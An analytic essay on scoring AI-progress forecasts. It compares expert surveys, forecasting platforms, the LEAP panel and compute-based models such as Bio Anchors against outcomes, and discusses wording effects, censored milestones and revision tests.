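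| Version | Question | Curves | Combining | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski | HLMI and FAOL pooled | Flexible | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| Original method | HLMI | Gamma | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method | FAOL | Gamma | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

The published paper gives 2116 for the FAOL median, not 2110. The gap between 2047 and 2073 comes mostly from pooling the two questions, whose separate dates fall on either side of 2073. On either question alone, the two methods give very similar 50% dates. The choice between mean and median matters mainly for the 20% and 80% dates, and Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement.

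Scorers should keep the HLMI and FAOL questions apart, because pooling them hides the evidence of a wording problem. The pooled date, 2073, is a compromise between two answers that can't both be right, and few respondents may hold it. The argument for pooling is that the questions are about nearly the same thing and readers will remember one number anyway. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of them gave only HLMI.

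Adamczewski's other suggestion, to show how widely experts disagree, is easier to accept. The middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. The 95% band on the original charts is much narrower because it shows only the uncertainty about the average, and casual readers can mistake it for the range of expert opinion.

Errors can also enter when survey results are written up. The LEAP expert panel's organisers at first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the experts had been asked to predict what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. The organisers corrected the report after readers objected.

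### An error budget for the 2047 date

The table ranks the known sources of survey error by how far they could move the HLMI date, with the measured ones first. Each row is a separate comparison, so the figures shouldn't be added up.

| Source | Possible shift in the date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Measured or calculated** | | |
| Asking about occupations instead of tasks | 69 years | Random assignment in 2023 |
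| Asking for probabilities instead of years | 17 years | Random assignment in 2023 |
| Leaving out other AI and robotics experts | 4 to 8 years | Two separate surveys, 2016 and 2017 |
| Method of combining answers | About 3 years | Two analyses of the 2016 data (2061 and 2058) |
| Sampling | About 2 years either way | Calculated from a published interval |
| Too few respondents in Asia | Under 1 year | Calculated from response rates |
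| Using two venues instead of six | Under 1 year | Comparison of 2023 respondents |
| **Guessed** | | |
| Non-response linked to views about AI | About 4 years if the groups differ by 5 | No data on non-respondents' views |
| Company staff who don't publish | Unknown | No survey reaches them |
| Exact definition of human-level AI | Unknown, perhaps several years | Only comparisons between different groups |

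The effects in the guessed rows could be larger than they appear, but they would have to be very large to match those in the top two. For non-response alone to shift the date by 17 years, non-respondents would have to differ from respondents by 20 years on average.

The ranking suggests that organisers have been misspending money. Between 2022 and 2023 they nearly quadrupled the number of respondents, which reduces a sampling error of a few years but not the differences between wordings. Paying fewer people to answer the same question in several forms, and then to reconcile their own answers, would probably teach us more.

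The top rows also imply a minimum error. If researchers have one underlying belief, the answers to at least one of two wordings must differ from that belief by at least half the gap between the two sets of answers. That makes the error at least 8.5 years for one of the two HLMI versions, and at least about 35 years for either HLMI or FAOL.

Scorers can use the range of forecasts produced by different question wordings to judge how much of a miss to attribute to the survey. If the outcome falls within that range, survey error could explain the whole miss. If AI passed a milestone before even the earliest forecast, the experts probably underestimated the pace of progress, and their error was at least the gap between that forecast and the actual date. This assumes that the respondents were reasonably typical experts and that their true belief lies within the range.

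The researchers' December 2024 forecast for a Millennium Prize-class problem was about 2054, 28 years later than the actual date of 2026. If the question's wording had doubled the wait, as much as the gap between asking for probabilities and asking for years, the researchers' real belief would have been 2039. If it had inflated the wait by a factor of 3.9, as asking about occupations instead of tasks does, their real belief would have been about 2032, still six years too late. Wording could therefore account for a large part of the error, but not all of it.

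## Scoring predicted dates, including those still in the future

A date forecast usually has no deadline. In 2016, AI researchers thought a machine would probably beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2019. When the writer Scott Alexander checked in June 2023, no machine had. The forecast was at least four years too early, but nobody could yet know the exact error.

When AI has not yet reached a milestone, statisticians call its date censored. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, because they know only that those patients survived at least that long. If they averaged the survival times of only the patients who had died, the treatment would look much deadlier than it was. Similarly, grading only the milestones that AI has reached makes it look as if forecasters expected too little progress, even if their dates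 were sound on the whole.

### Comparing expected milestones with actual ones

A fair test includes every milestone on the list, reached or not. For each one, the scorer takes the forecast probability that AI would reach it by the scoring date. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of milestones reached. For example, if ten milestones each have a 30% chance, AI should reach about three. The forecasters underestimated progress if AI reached more milestones than expected, and overestimated it if AI reached fewer.

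The test needs a probability for the scoring date, and survey organisers often publish only a median date for each milestone. With the raw answers, a scorer could read the probability off the combined curves that Adamczewski describes. Without them, a simple curve can fill the gap:

Chance by the scoring date = 1 − 0.5^(t/m)

Here m is the median wait in years, and t is the number of years from the survey to the scoring date. The curve assumes the event is equally likely in every year until it happens, and it reaches a 10% probability after about 15% of the median wait. The AI Impacts curves for HLMI and FAOL reached 10% after roughly 15 to 20% of the median wait in both 2016 and 2023, so the approximation is reasonable.

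The table applies it to eight of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey. The median waits come from Grace and colleagues, and the outcomes from Alexander's grading in Asterisk seven years after the survey.

| Milestone | Median wait (years) | Chance by June 2023 | Reached by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 3.0 | 80% | No |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | 74% | Yes |
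| Fold laundry as well as shop staff | 5.6 | 58% | No |
| Answer factual questions using the web | 7.2 | 49% | Yes |
| Write simple Python code | 8.2 | 45% | Yes |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 9.6 | 40% | Yes |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 11.4 | 35% | No |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 43.4 | 11% | No |
| Total | | 3.9 | 4 |

All four milestones that AI reached came before their median predicted dates, by up to about three years. Scoring only those four would suggest that the forecasts clearly underestimated AI progress. The fair test shows no bias because it also counts AI's failures at Angry Birds and laundry.

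The same calculation works for the full list, and for the 2022 survey.

| Forecasts, scored in June 2023 | Milestones | Expected | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, full list | 32 | 13 | 11 |
| 2016 survey, games and robots only | 10 | 5.0 | 1 |
| 2016 survey, answering questions and writing text or code only | 7 | 2.6 | 6 |
| 2022 survey, milestones not reached before 2022 | 28 | 3 | 7 |

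For the full 2016 list, the gap between the 13 milestones expected and the 11 reached is small enough to be chance. If the milestones were independent, the number reached would typically differ from the expected number by two or three. A curve that starts more slowly lowers the expected number to 11 or 12, even closer to the number reached.

The total is good because two large errors cancel. Researchers expected AI to reach about five of the ten milestones in games and robotics, and it reached one. They expected it to reach fewer than three of the seven in answering questions and writing, and it reached six. Grouping results after seeing them can produce patterns by chance, so the difference between these two rows is better treated as a hypothesis to test on other surveys. Still, it suggests that "researchers underestimate AI" is too simple a summary of the 2016 survey.

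### Alexander's two verdicts

Alexander judged the 2016 survey "just right". By his count, the experts had placed six milestones too early and six too late, and had correctly predicted 2023 for the school essay. But the median that Grace and colleagues published for the essay is 9.6 years, which means early 2026. Alexander appears to have used only answers from people who were asked for a year, which tend to be earlier than answers given as probabilities. With the published medians, at least nine of the 11 milestones AI had reached came earlier than predicted, and only four that it hadn't reached were overdue. His verdict still holds under the fair test, but the six-six split depends on how the question was worded.

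The 2022 survey lowered Alexander's opinion of the experts. Nine milestones had come earlier than its respondents expected and none later. Eight of the nine fell outside their 90% intervals. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, met five milestones that the experts had put four to ten years away.

The nine-to-nil score is weaker evidence than it looks. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, for Angry Birds again, so no milestone could have been overdue by June 2023. Comparing the expected and actual counts is fairer. The forecasts implied that about three of the 28 open milestones would have happened by then, and as many as seven did (one or two may have happened just before the survey). If the milestones were independent, seven or more would happen only about 3% of the time. They weren't independent, since one chatbot accounted for five of them, so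 the result suggests that the forecasts underestimated progress but doesn't prove a lasting bias.

Censoring doesn't affect Alexander's other evidence. The organisers had kept the 2016 wording, so the survey included some milestones that AI had already reached. A poker program had beaten a World Series champion in 2019, yet the median respondent in 2022 put that milestone in 2027. The experts also had little idea of the order in which milestones would be reached, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order. Asking people about things that have already happened may confuse them, but the experts did no better on the ChatGPT milestones, which were still open during the survey.

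### What has happened since 2023

The 2016 forecasts implied that AI should have reached about 17 of the 32 milestones by October 2026, six more than Alexander counted in 2023. Two of those six are probably in mathematics. AI systems earned perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad, so they could presumably match the best entrants in the Putnam competition for university students, a milestone the 2016 respondents expected around 2050. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. That mostly meets the milestone on publishable theorems, which had a median of about 2060 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. The definition also requires AI to come up with the theorems itself, so a strict grader might not count this milestone yet.

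The other four would have to come from milestones such as translation, telephone banking, realistic speech and pop songs. That seems likely, but judges would have to check it using the original definitions. Even then, the 2016 survey would be close to unbiased on its own list.

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues added tasks including building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model without help. Researchers gave each at least a 50% chance by 2028, which implies at least a one-in-three chance by October 2026. Today's coding agents can very probably do both. That is a mild surprise, since the forecasts implied an average of at least about 0.7 successes across the two tasks.

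A much bigger surprise came in September 2026, when AI solved a Millennium Prize-class problem that the December 2024 survey's median had placed around 2054. A median wait of 29 years implies a 4% chance of success within 21 months. Other forecasters were not much closer. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median expert forecast of 60% by 2040, or about 6% a year if spread evenly, on a question that also allowed AI to "substantially assist" a human solver.

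This milestone alone can't show bias. A fair test of the 2024 survey would use its whole list of milestones, including the dull ones that haven't been reached yet.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

Nobody can score forecasts of HLMI this way yet. The 2016 survey's median of 2061 implies about a 15% chance by the end of 2026, so the absence of HLMI today is consistent with the survey, but it is also consistent with a median of 2150. Until HLMI arrives, its absence can only count against people who expected it early, and a forecast that is decades too late will keep a good score. For example, someone who in 2016 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2026 now has a log score of −0.69, while the survey's is −0.16.

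In the meantime, people can check how forecasters change their minds. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 30% chance of reaching some milestone by 2040. Next year there is a 25% chance of impressive results, which would raise the figure to 60%, and a 75% chance of dull ones, which would lower it to 20%. The weighted average of the possible future figures is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%, the same as today's. The two must be equal, because a forecaster who expected the figure to be higher next year should already have raised it.

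A rational forecaster's probability for a fixed date should not drift in a predictable direction, and the revision test checks for such drift. If the same people keep raising their probability for 2040, year after year and on many questions, they are probably reacting too slowly to the evidence.

The median year, by contrast, can drift even if the forecaster makes no mistake. Suppose a forecaster thinks HLMI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, with a median wait of 45 years. After six years without HLMI, the median wait is still 45 years, so the median date has moved six years later. The probability of HLMI by a fixed date also falls slightly each year it doesn't arrive, which balances the small chance that it would have jumped to 100%. So until a milestone is reached, a rational forecaster with no other news should move their forecast slightly later. A steady move earlier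 is therefore stronger evidence of reacting slowly to news than it first seems.

The table shows the HLMI forecasts from the three AI Impacts surveys. The last column uses the simple curve.

| Survey | Median date | Median wait | Date of a 10% chance | Chance by 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2025 | 38% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37 years | 2029 | 37% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2027 | 50% |

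If the only news had been that HLMI hadn't arrived, the 2016 median would have become about 2067 by 2022. It was 2060, so researchers had in effect moved their forecast about seven years earlier. The median then moved another 13 years earlier in a single year, the one in which ChatGPT came out. Big news should cause big revisions, so that one jump is not a predictable drift. The dates for full automation of labour moved in both directions, from 2136 to 2164 to 2116. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which reports AI Impacts' 2024 results, has "sooner than we thought" in its subtitle, so the move earlier seems to have continued. Two or three revisions are too few to test for predictable drift.

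Surveys pose another problem for the revision test, which is meant to measure how people change their minds. Only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016, so some of the change between the two surveys may come from differences in who replied.

### Dates that stay the same distance away

Alexander also compared the 2016 and 2022 predictions for narrow milestones and found that the median milestone's predicted date had moved three years later. Under Platt's Law, the joke that strong AI is always about 30 years away, the dates would have moved six years. Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number that sounds reasonable ("hard but not impossible") and would choose the same number in any year. That would explain how the experts of 2016 could look prescient about 2022 while the experts of 2022 looked foolish.

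A predicted date that stays the same number of years away isn't always a sign of carelessness, because a forecaster who thinks a milestone is equally likely to be reached in each year that it remains open would predict this way too. This explanation applies only to milestones that haven't been reached, so it can't justify the poker forecast, which was pushed later by eight years after a machine had already won.

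In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the field's beginnings. More than a third of them put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Since the predictions come from different people in different decades, they can't show that any one forecaster's predicted date drifted over time. But the 15-to-25-year predictions made before 2000 can be scored, because their dates have passed, and they overestimated progress.

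Forecasts from before 2020 erred in the opposite direction from recent ones, and people who distrust AI forecasts often cite them. Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 review for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, makes that record look less bad. He found that the excitement peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later accounts often exaggerate how extreme it was. After 1973, few experts said that human-level AI was coming soon. Most of the individual forecasts in the collection he studied came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed around 2011. A few famous failures from a small group are weak evidence about AI researchers today, and a list of remembered predictions, like any list of loud ones, is not a representative sample.

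### How far forecasters have moved since 2020

Metaculus has two questions about when general AI will arrive. The one Alexander calls easier requires a system that can, among other things, pass the SAT college entrance exam and play video games. The community's predicted date began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3. It then rose by about 15 years, for no reason Alexander could find, before falling sharply in April 2022, when Google published its PaLM model. PaLM mainly confirmed that bigger models keep getting better, which many forecasters already believed. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly affected the date. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus dates for general AI have gone from about 50 years away to about five.

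The revision test can also catch reversals like this one. For a rational forecaster who starts at probability p, the squared changes in the forecast, added up until the question resolves, should average p(1 − p). For someone who starts at 30%, that is 0.21. If they go from 30% to 60%, back to 30% and up to 60% again, their total is already 0.27. One such case could be bad luck, but forecasters who regularly exceed the expected total are overreacting to news or to each other. The Metaculus forecast's swing down, up and down again is the kind of movement the test is meant to detect, but nobody can run the test exactly on that question, because the published history gives dates rather than probabilities and the crowd kept changing.

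Two members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, have left an unusually complete record of their predicted dates. The next table draws on the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and, for April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The years are medians for artificial general intelligence, which the group now defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The earliest entries are rough conversions.

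| When | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

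Lifland revised the forecast five times between 2021 and April 2025, each time to an earlier date (one revision, to 2035 in mid-2024, isn't in the table). If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction only one time in 16. Lifland says the 2021 date came partly from a rule of thumb that people interested in AI safety lean toward short timelines. The later revisions reversed this correction for other people's supposed bias.

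Kokotajlo's forecasts have drifted less since 2020. In November 2020 Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that AI would pass a "point of no return" by 2030, and in January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for general AI was the end of 2030. In between, the median moved earlier, to 2027, and then back to 2030.

Newspapers reported the change to a later date as an expert postponing the end of the world. The AI Futures Project objected that several articles had compared the most likely year in *AI 2027* with a later median. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, so his forecast moved by less than three years. Measuring a revision requires comparing one median with another.

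A scorer should also remove the effects of changes in measurement or definition before looking for drift, because those changes aren't news about AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again, partly because new models did better than expected and partly because it switched to a new version of METR's test, on which progress looks faster. The August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave slightly earlier dates still, and by then the group had decided that its forecasts would assume no deliberate slowdown.

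Predicted dates moved sharply in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speed-up due to AI was 1.7 times. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. All of them now expect that, if nobody slows development down, an AI that can replace a company's best researchers will arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of general AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

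In December 2025 the group moved its forecast later, partly because it expected little speed-up from AI, and 11 months later it moved the forecast earlier again because of the size of that speed-up. That looks like an overcorrection, although METR's estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and a figure near the bottom of that range would have been much closer to what the model predicted.

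Many other people revised their dates in the same weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected a number of these revisions, including one by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and noted that there were many sceptics. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported experts who think it could come as soon as 2027. These revisions were largely reactions to one report, so they are not independent evidence. Sarma and colleagues argue that the signal is stronger because surveys, markets and computing-based models have all moved earlier, but the same caution applies because all three reflect the same AI systems.

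### What went wrong with the biological anchors

Some forecasts come from a model with explicit inputs, which a scorer can check long before the predicted date. A good example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as Biological Anchors. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI, using guesses based on the human brain and on evolution. The model then projected the growth in available computation to find the year when there would be enough. The median was 2052. In 2022 Cotra moved it to 2040, partly because language models had done better than expected.

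In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander went through the inputs to Cotra's forecast, relying on an earlier check by John Crox that used Epoch AI's data. The quantity that matters is "effective compute", the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

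Cotra's forecasts for spending and the price of chips were close, but Cotra put algorithmic progress at 30% a year and it was actually about 200%. Because growth rates multiply, logarithms are the fair way to divide up the error. The whole shortfall is ln(10.7/3.6) = 1.09, and algorithmic progress accounts for ln(3.0/1.3) = 0.84 of it, or about three-quarters. When Crox put the corrected numbers into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

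Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress rested mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra then lowered the estimate, reasoning that researchers improve faster on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks than they would on general intelligence. Later work suggested that the study's figure was instead too low, because matching an old system is an easy task where most of the gains have already been made. The report describes this as the input Cotra had researched least. According to Alexander, the smaller errors were all in the same direction as the large one.

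Alexander calls the headline date about twenty years too late, but human-level AI hasn't arrived, so he is comparing one forecast with newer forecasts. The measured growth of effective compute is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on current beliefs about 2030. Over the model's first five years, effective compute grew about 1.85 times as fast as the model predicted, measured on a logarithmic scale.

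The report's range was also too narrow, since it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that the report treated inputs such as algorithmic progress as single numbers when they should have been ranges. A range of 30% to 200% a year for algorithmic progress would have put much more probability on the 2030s.

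## Scoring forecasting platforms and repeated expert panels

In August 2021, the research group of Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt opened a contest to forecast AI progress. Professional forecasters on the Hypermind platform predicted the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each question carried $5,000 in prizes. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt 2022) reported the first results.

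| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score | Signed error (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +1.94 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% | +0.47 |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher | Positive |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the software) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Negative |

The MATH and MMLU scores were both far in the tails of the forecast distributions. This may be partly because Hypermind's website limited how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a wider range would have covered the MMLU score, but that the MATH score would very likely still have been a big surprise. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without this limit from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record. The June 2022 MATH score was at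 about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

The MATH error also depended on a single day. A model called Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day of the deadline. Had the deadline been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about 6 points too high. The longer-range forecasts are better evidence. In 2021, the forecasters did not expect AI to pass 50% until 2025, and one day hardly matters to an error of three years.

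By June 2023 the MATH record was 69.6%, compared with the 21% that the contest's forecasters had expected in 2021. A follow-up, Steinhardt (2023), *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, found that newer forecasts for the same date did much better. Steinhardt's own forecasts, from July 2022, were slightly too high on MATH and somewhat too low on MMLU, with the outcomes at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his predictions. Metaculus's forecasts from the same day were similar. Hypermind's forecasts from a month later covered the MATH score but again missed badly on MMLU.

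The July 2022 forecasts were made 11 months ahead, so it is fairer to compare them with the contest's forecast for June 2022, made nine to 11 months ahead, than with the 21%, made 22 months ahead. The contest's June 2022 forecast was 38 points too low, so at roughly equal horizons forecasters did far better the second time. They may have learned from the first miss, or the second year may have had no surprise as large as Minerva.

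### Freezing the forecast

A platform such as Metaculus lets people revise their forecasts until a question closes, so its last forecast may come when the outcome is nearly known. Survey respondents answer once, perhaps a year ahead. Comparing that last forecast with theirs would make the platform look better even if its users had foreseen nothing.

A scorer can compare groups' forecasts as they stood at a fixed lead time, such as 12 months before the deadline, which also lets the scorer combine questions from different years. Comparing forecasts as they stood on the same calendar date is better when a big announcement came between two groups' answers, because every group had the chance to see the same news.

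A recently dated forecast can still reflect old opinions. One reader of Steinhardt's follow-up asked whether some of Hypermind's 2022 forecasts were left over from people who had answered in 2021 and never updated. In the first round of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would pass 55% by 2024, although Minerva had just raised it to 50%. They seem not to have taken that result into account, and their final forecasts were much higher. Scorers should therefore say which round of forecasts they used.

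Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and his own forecasts first, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. But the tournament asked about 2024, so Steinhardt judged its forecasts against a newer Metaculus forecast instead of an outcome. This favors Metaculus because it measures agreement with Metaculus. Steinhardt also notes that his own record covers only two questions.

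### Metaculus's AI Progress tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a large set of AI questions from Metaculus, with prize money for accuracy. Prieto (2023) scored the results in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. The tournament had 111 questions with horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 of them had a clear outcome by June 2023. Each attracted between 25 and 100 forecasters.

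For each question, Prieto found the percentile of Metaculus's combined forecast at closing where the outcome fell, reversing the scale when a lower number meant more progress. Across all 69 questions, the percentiles did not differ significantly from the even spread that unbiased forecasts produce. The result changed when Prieto split the questions into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Forecasters' error |
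|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best scores on text and image tests | Underestimated progress |
| Computing power | Supercomputer speeds, chip performance per dollar | Overestimated progress |
| Publications | New papers in a subfield by a given date | Overestimated progress |
| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Slightly overestimated progress, but consistent with no bias |

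There was no overall bias because opposite errors cancelled out, as in the 2016 researcher survey. The gap between benchmarks and each of the other categories was statistically significant (p < 0.01), although the confidence intervals for benchmarks and economic indicators overlapped slightly.

Those tests assume that the questions are independent, which they probably weren't. The 69 questions fall into four categories of about 17 each. If errors within a category have a correlation of 0.3, 17 questions provide about as much information as three independent ones. A few strong language models could have produced most of the benchmark surprises. Technology shares also fell sharply in 2022, so some of the disappointing economic results may not reflect misjudgement about AI.

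Prieto gives other reasons for caution:

- Nobody else had thoroughly checked the analysis.
- Some questions had little to do with AI. The supercomputers in one ranking mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest have no graphics processors, the chips that AI developers mainly use.
- The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field.
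- Most of the questions came due before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, or very soon after it.

The results therefore fit the idea that AI does better on tests than people expect while its wider effects lag behind, but they don't establish it. The 34 resolved questions in an earlier Metaculus set, from late 2019 and early 2020, showed no bias, though Prieto thought the set was too small to draw conclusions about separate categories. A 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus found weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress.

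The tournament's forecasts weren't very accurate either. Prieto used a version of the log score in which zero means no better than spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. The tournament's average was 0.70, against 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, and about 30% of its forecasts scored below zero. When a forecast was too high, the outcome was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th, so the forecasters were overconfident. Scores weren't noticeably worse for longer horizons or smaller crowds.

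Metaculus responded to an earlier critic by analyzing 152 AI questions on its site. It found that the forecasts were significantly better than chance but worse than the site's average. AI questions may be harder than others, so this gap doesn't show that the forecasters were careless.

### Who is on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in June 2025. Over the first three surveys, 339 experts took part: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions. Each survey has five or six questions, and a new one goes out roughly once a month.

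Panellists see background information, recent figures and the resolution rules before they answer. For most quantities, they give a median and a 25th and 75th percentile. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and the Institute awards extra prizes for accuracy, measured with proper scoring rules. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on a survey, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29.

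The panel has some of the same selection problems as the researcher surveys. Among the experts who replied, 28% had ties to effective altruism, twice the share among those invited. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who replied. The Institute weighted the answers to correct for this, and the results barely changed. Forecasts from economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy researchers also differed little. Leaving out company staff may therefore distort surveys of published authors less than feared, although the laboratory employees who declined to join LEAP could think differently.

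LEAP's main advantage is that it can ask the same people again, which matters because people drop out. 23% fewer experts completed the second survey than the first. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first survey about how much AI will affect society by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to the Industrial Revolution. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Changes in who replied can't explain those increases, but one revision can't show that their views drift in a predictable direction.

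Some of the panel's questions can't reveal a shared bias, because the panel's own opinion will determine the answers. For example, one question is in what year more than half of the panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If they all use too strict a standard, their forecast and the official outcome will both be late.

### The panel's forecasts and what happened

The table gives one group's median for each question that has both a forecast and a later figure. Errors are in log-odds for the two benchmarks and log ratios for the rest.

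| Question | Deadline | Median forecast | Latest figure | Error so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | End of 2025 | 27% (public) | 40.7% | +0.62 |
| Work hours in which people use generative AI | End of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% | +0.35 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems (programming) | 2026 | 14% (experts) | At least 33% | At least +1.11 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | End of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours (May 2026) | −0.09 |
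| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | End of 2026 | $90bn (superforecasters) | $100bn (July 2026) | +0.11 |

By August, when Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 29% on FrontierMath, the public's forecast for the end of 2025 was already too low. Respondents to the AI Digest survey, who answered about half a year earlier than the public, had a median forecast of 40%, almost exactly the final score given in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The public did worse despite a shorter horizon, so timing doesn't explain the gap between the groups. Experts and superforecasters expected higher scores than the public did, but their longer-range forecasts were also too low. The median expert predicted 75% by the end of 2030, and AI reached 94% in September 2026.

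Todd's own FrontierMath forecast may have been for January 2026 rather than the end of 2026, which would reduce its error from +62 points to about +9. Todd gives the forecast as 32% for the end of 2026, but LEAP's main FrontierMath question asked about the first day of 2026, 2028 and 2031. Todd also describes the forecast as more bullish than most. That description fits January 2026, for which the public's median forecast was 27%, better than the end of 2026, since the public expected 38% by January 2028. A later LEAP survey also covered FrontierMath, so anyone using this number should check the original answer.

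The result on AI-assisted work depends on the starting figure. Panellists saw an estimate that people used generative AI in 2% of American work hours, and their forecast of 4% implied that use would double. A later version of the same study estimated about 4.1% for November 2024, with a range from 1.6% to 6.6%. If the outcome of 5.7% is comparable with the revised estimate, use grew by only about 40%. The forecast underestimated the level of use and probably overestimated its growth, so it's weak evidence of bias in either direction.

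The clearest miss was on LiveCodeBench Pro. LEAP's panellists answered between 20 November and 20 December 2025, and soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that experts were substantially underestimating progress. But a reader pointed out in a comment that the test had only 15 problems. Four models had each solved one, making three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, about three more than the expert forecast. Todd reports a score of 53% by the end of 2025.

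The spring 2026 survey asked about METR's time horizon, a measure of task length, at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR published a score of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The increase from 1.5 hours was nearly 90% of the growth that experts expected by December, measured on a logarithmic scale. Anyone who answered after 8 May had an easier question, so a scorer should separate those answers from the earlier ones.

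The Institute's main accuracy report covers the 2022 tournament. The Institute appears not to have published a similar report on LEAP, and its posts cover only individual questions. Todd's review is therefore the most useful overall scorecard for now.

### Todd's comparisons in December 2026

Many of the forecasts that Todd scored in October were for the end of 2026, so they are subject to one-sided early scoring. Only the end-2025 questions, on FrontierMath and AI-assisted work, did not have this problem. Both outcomes exceeded the forecasts, but the second result is fragile.

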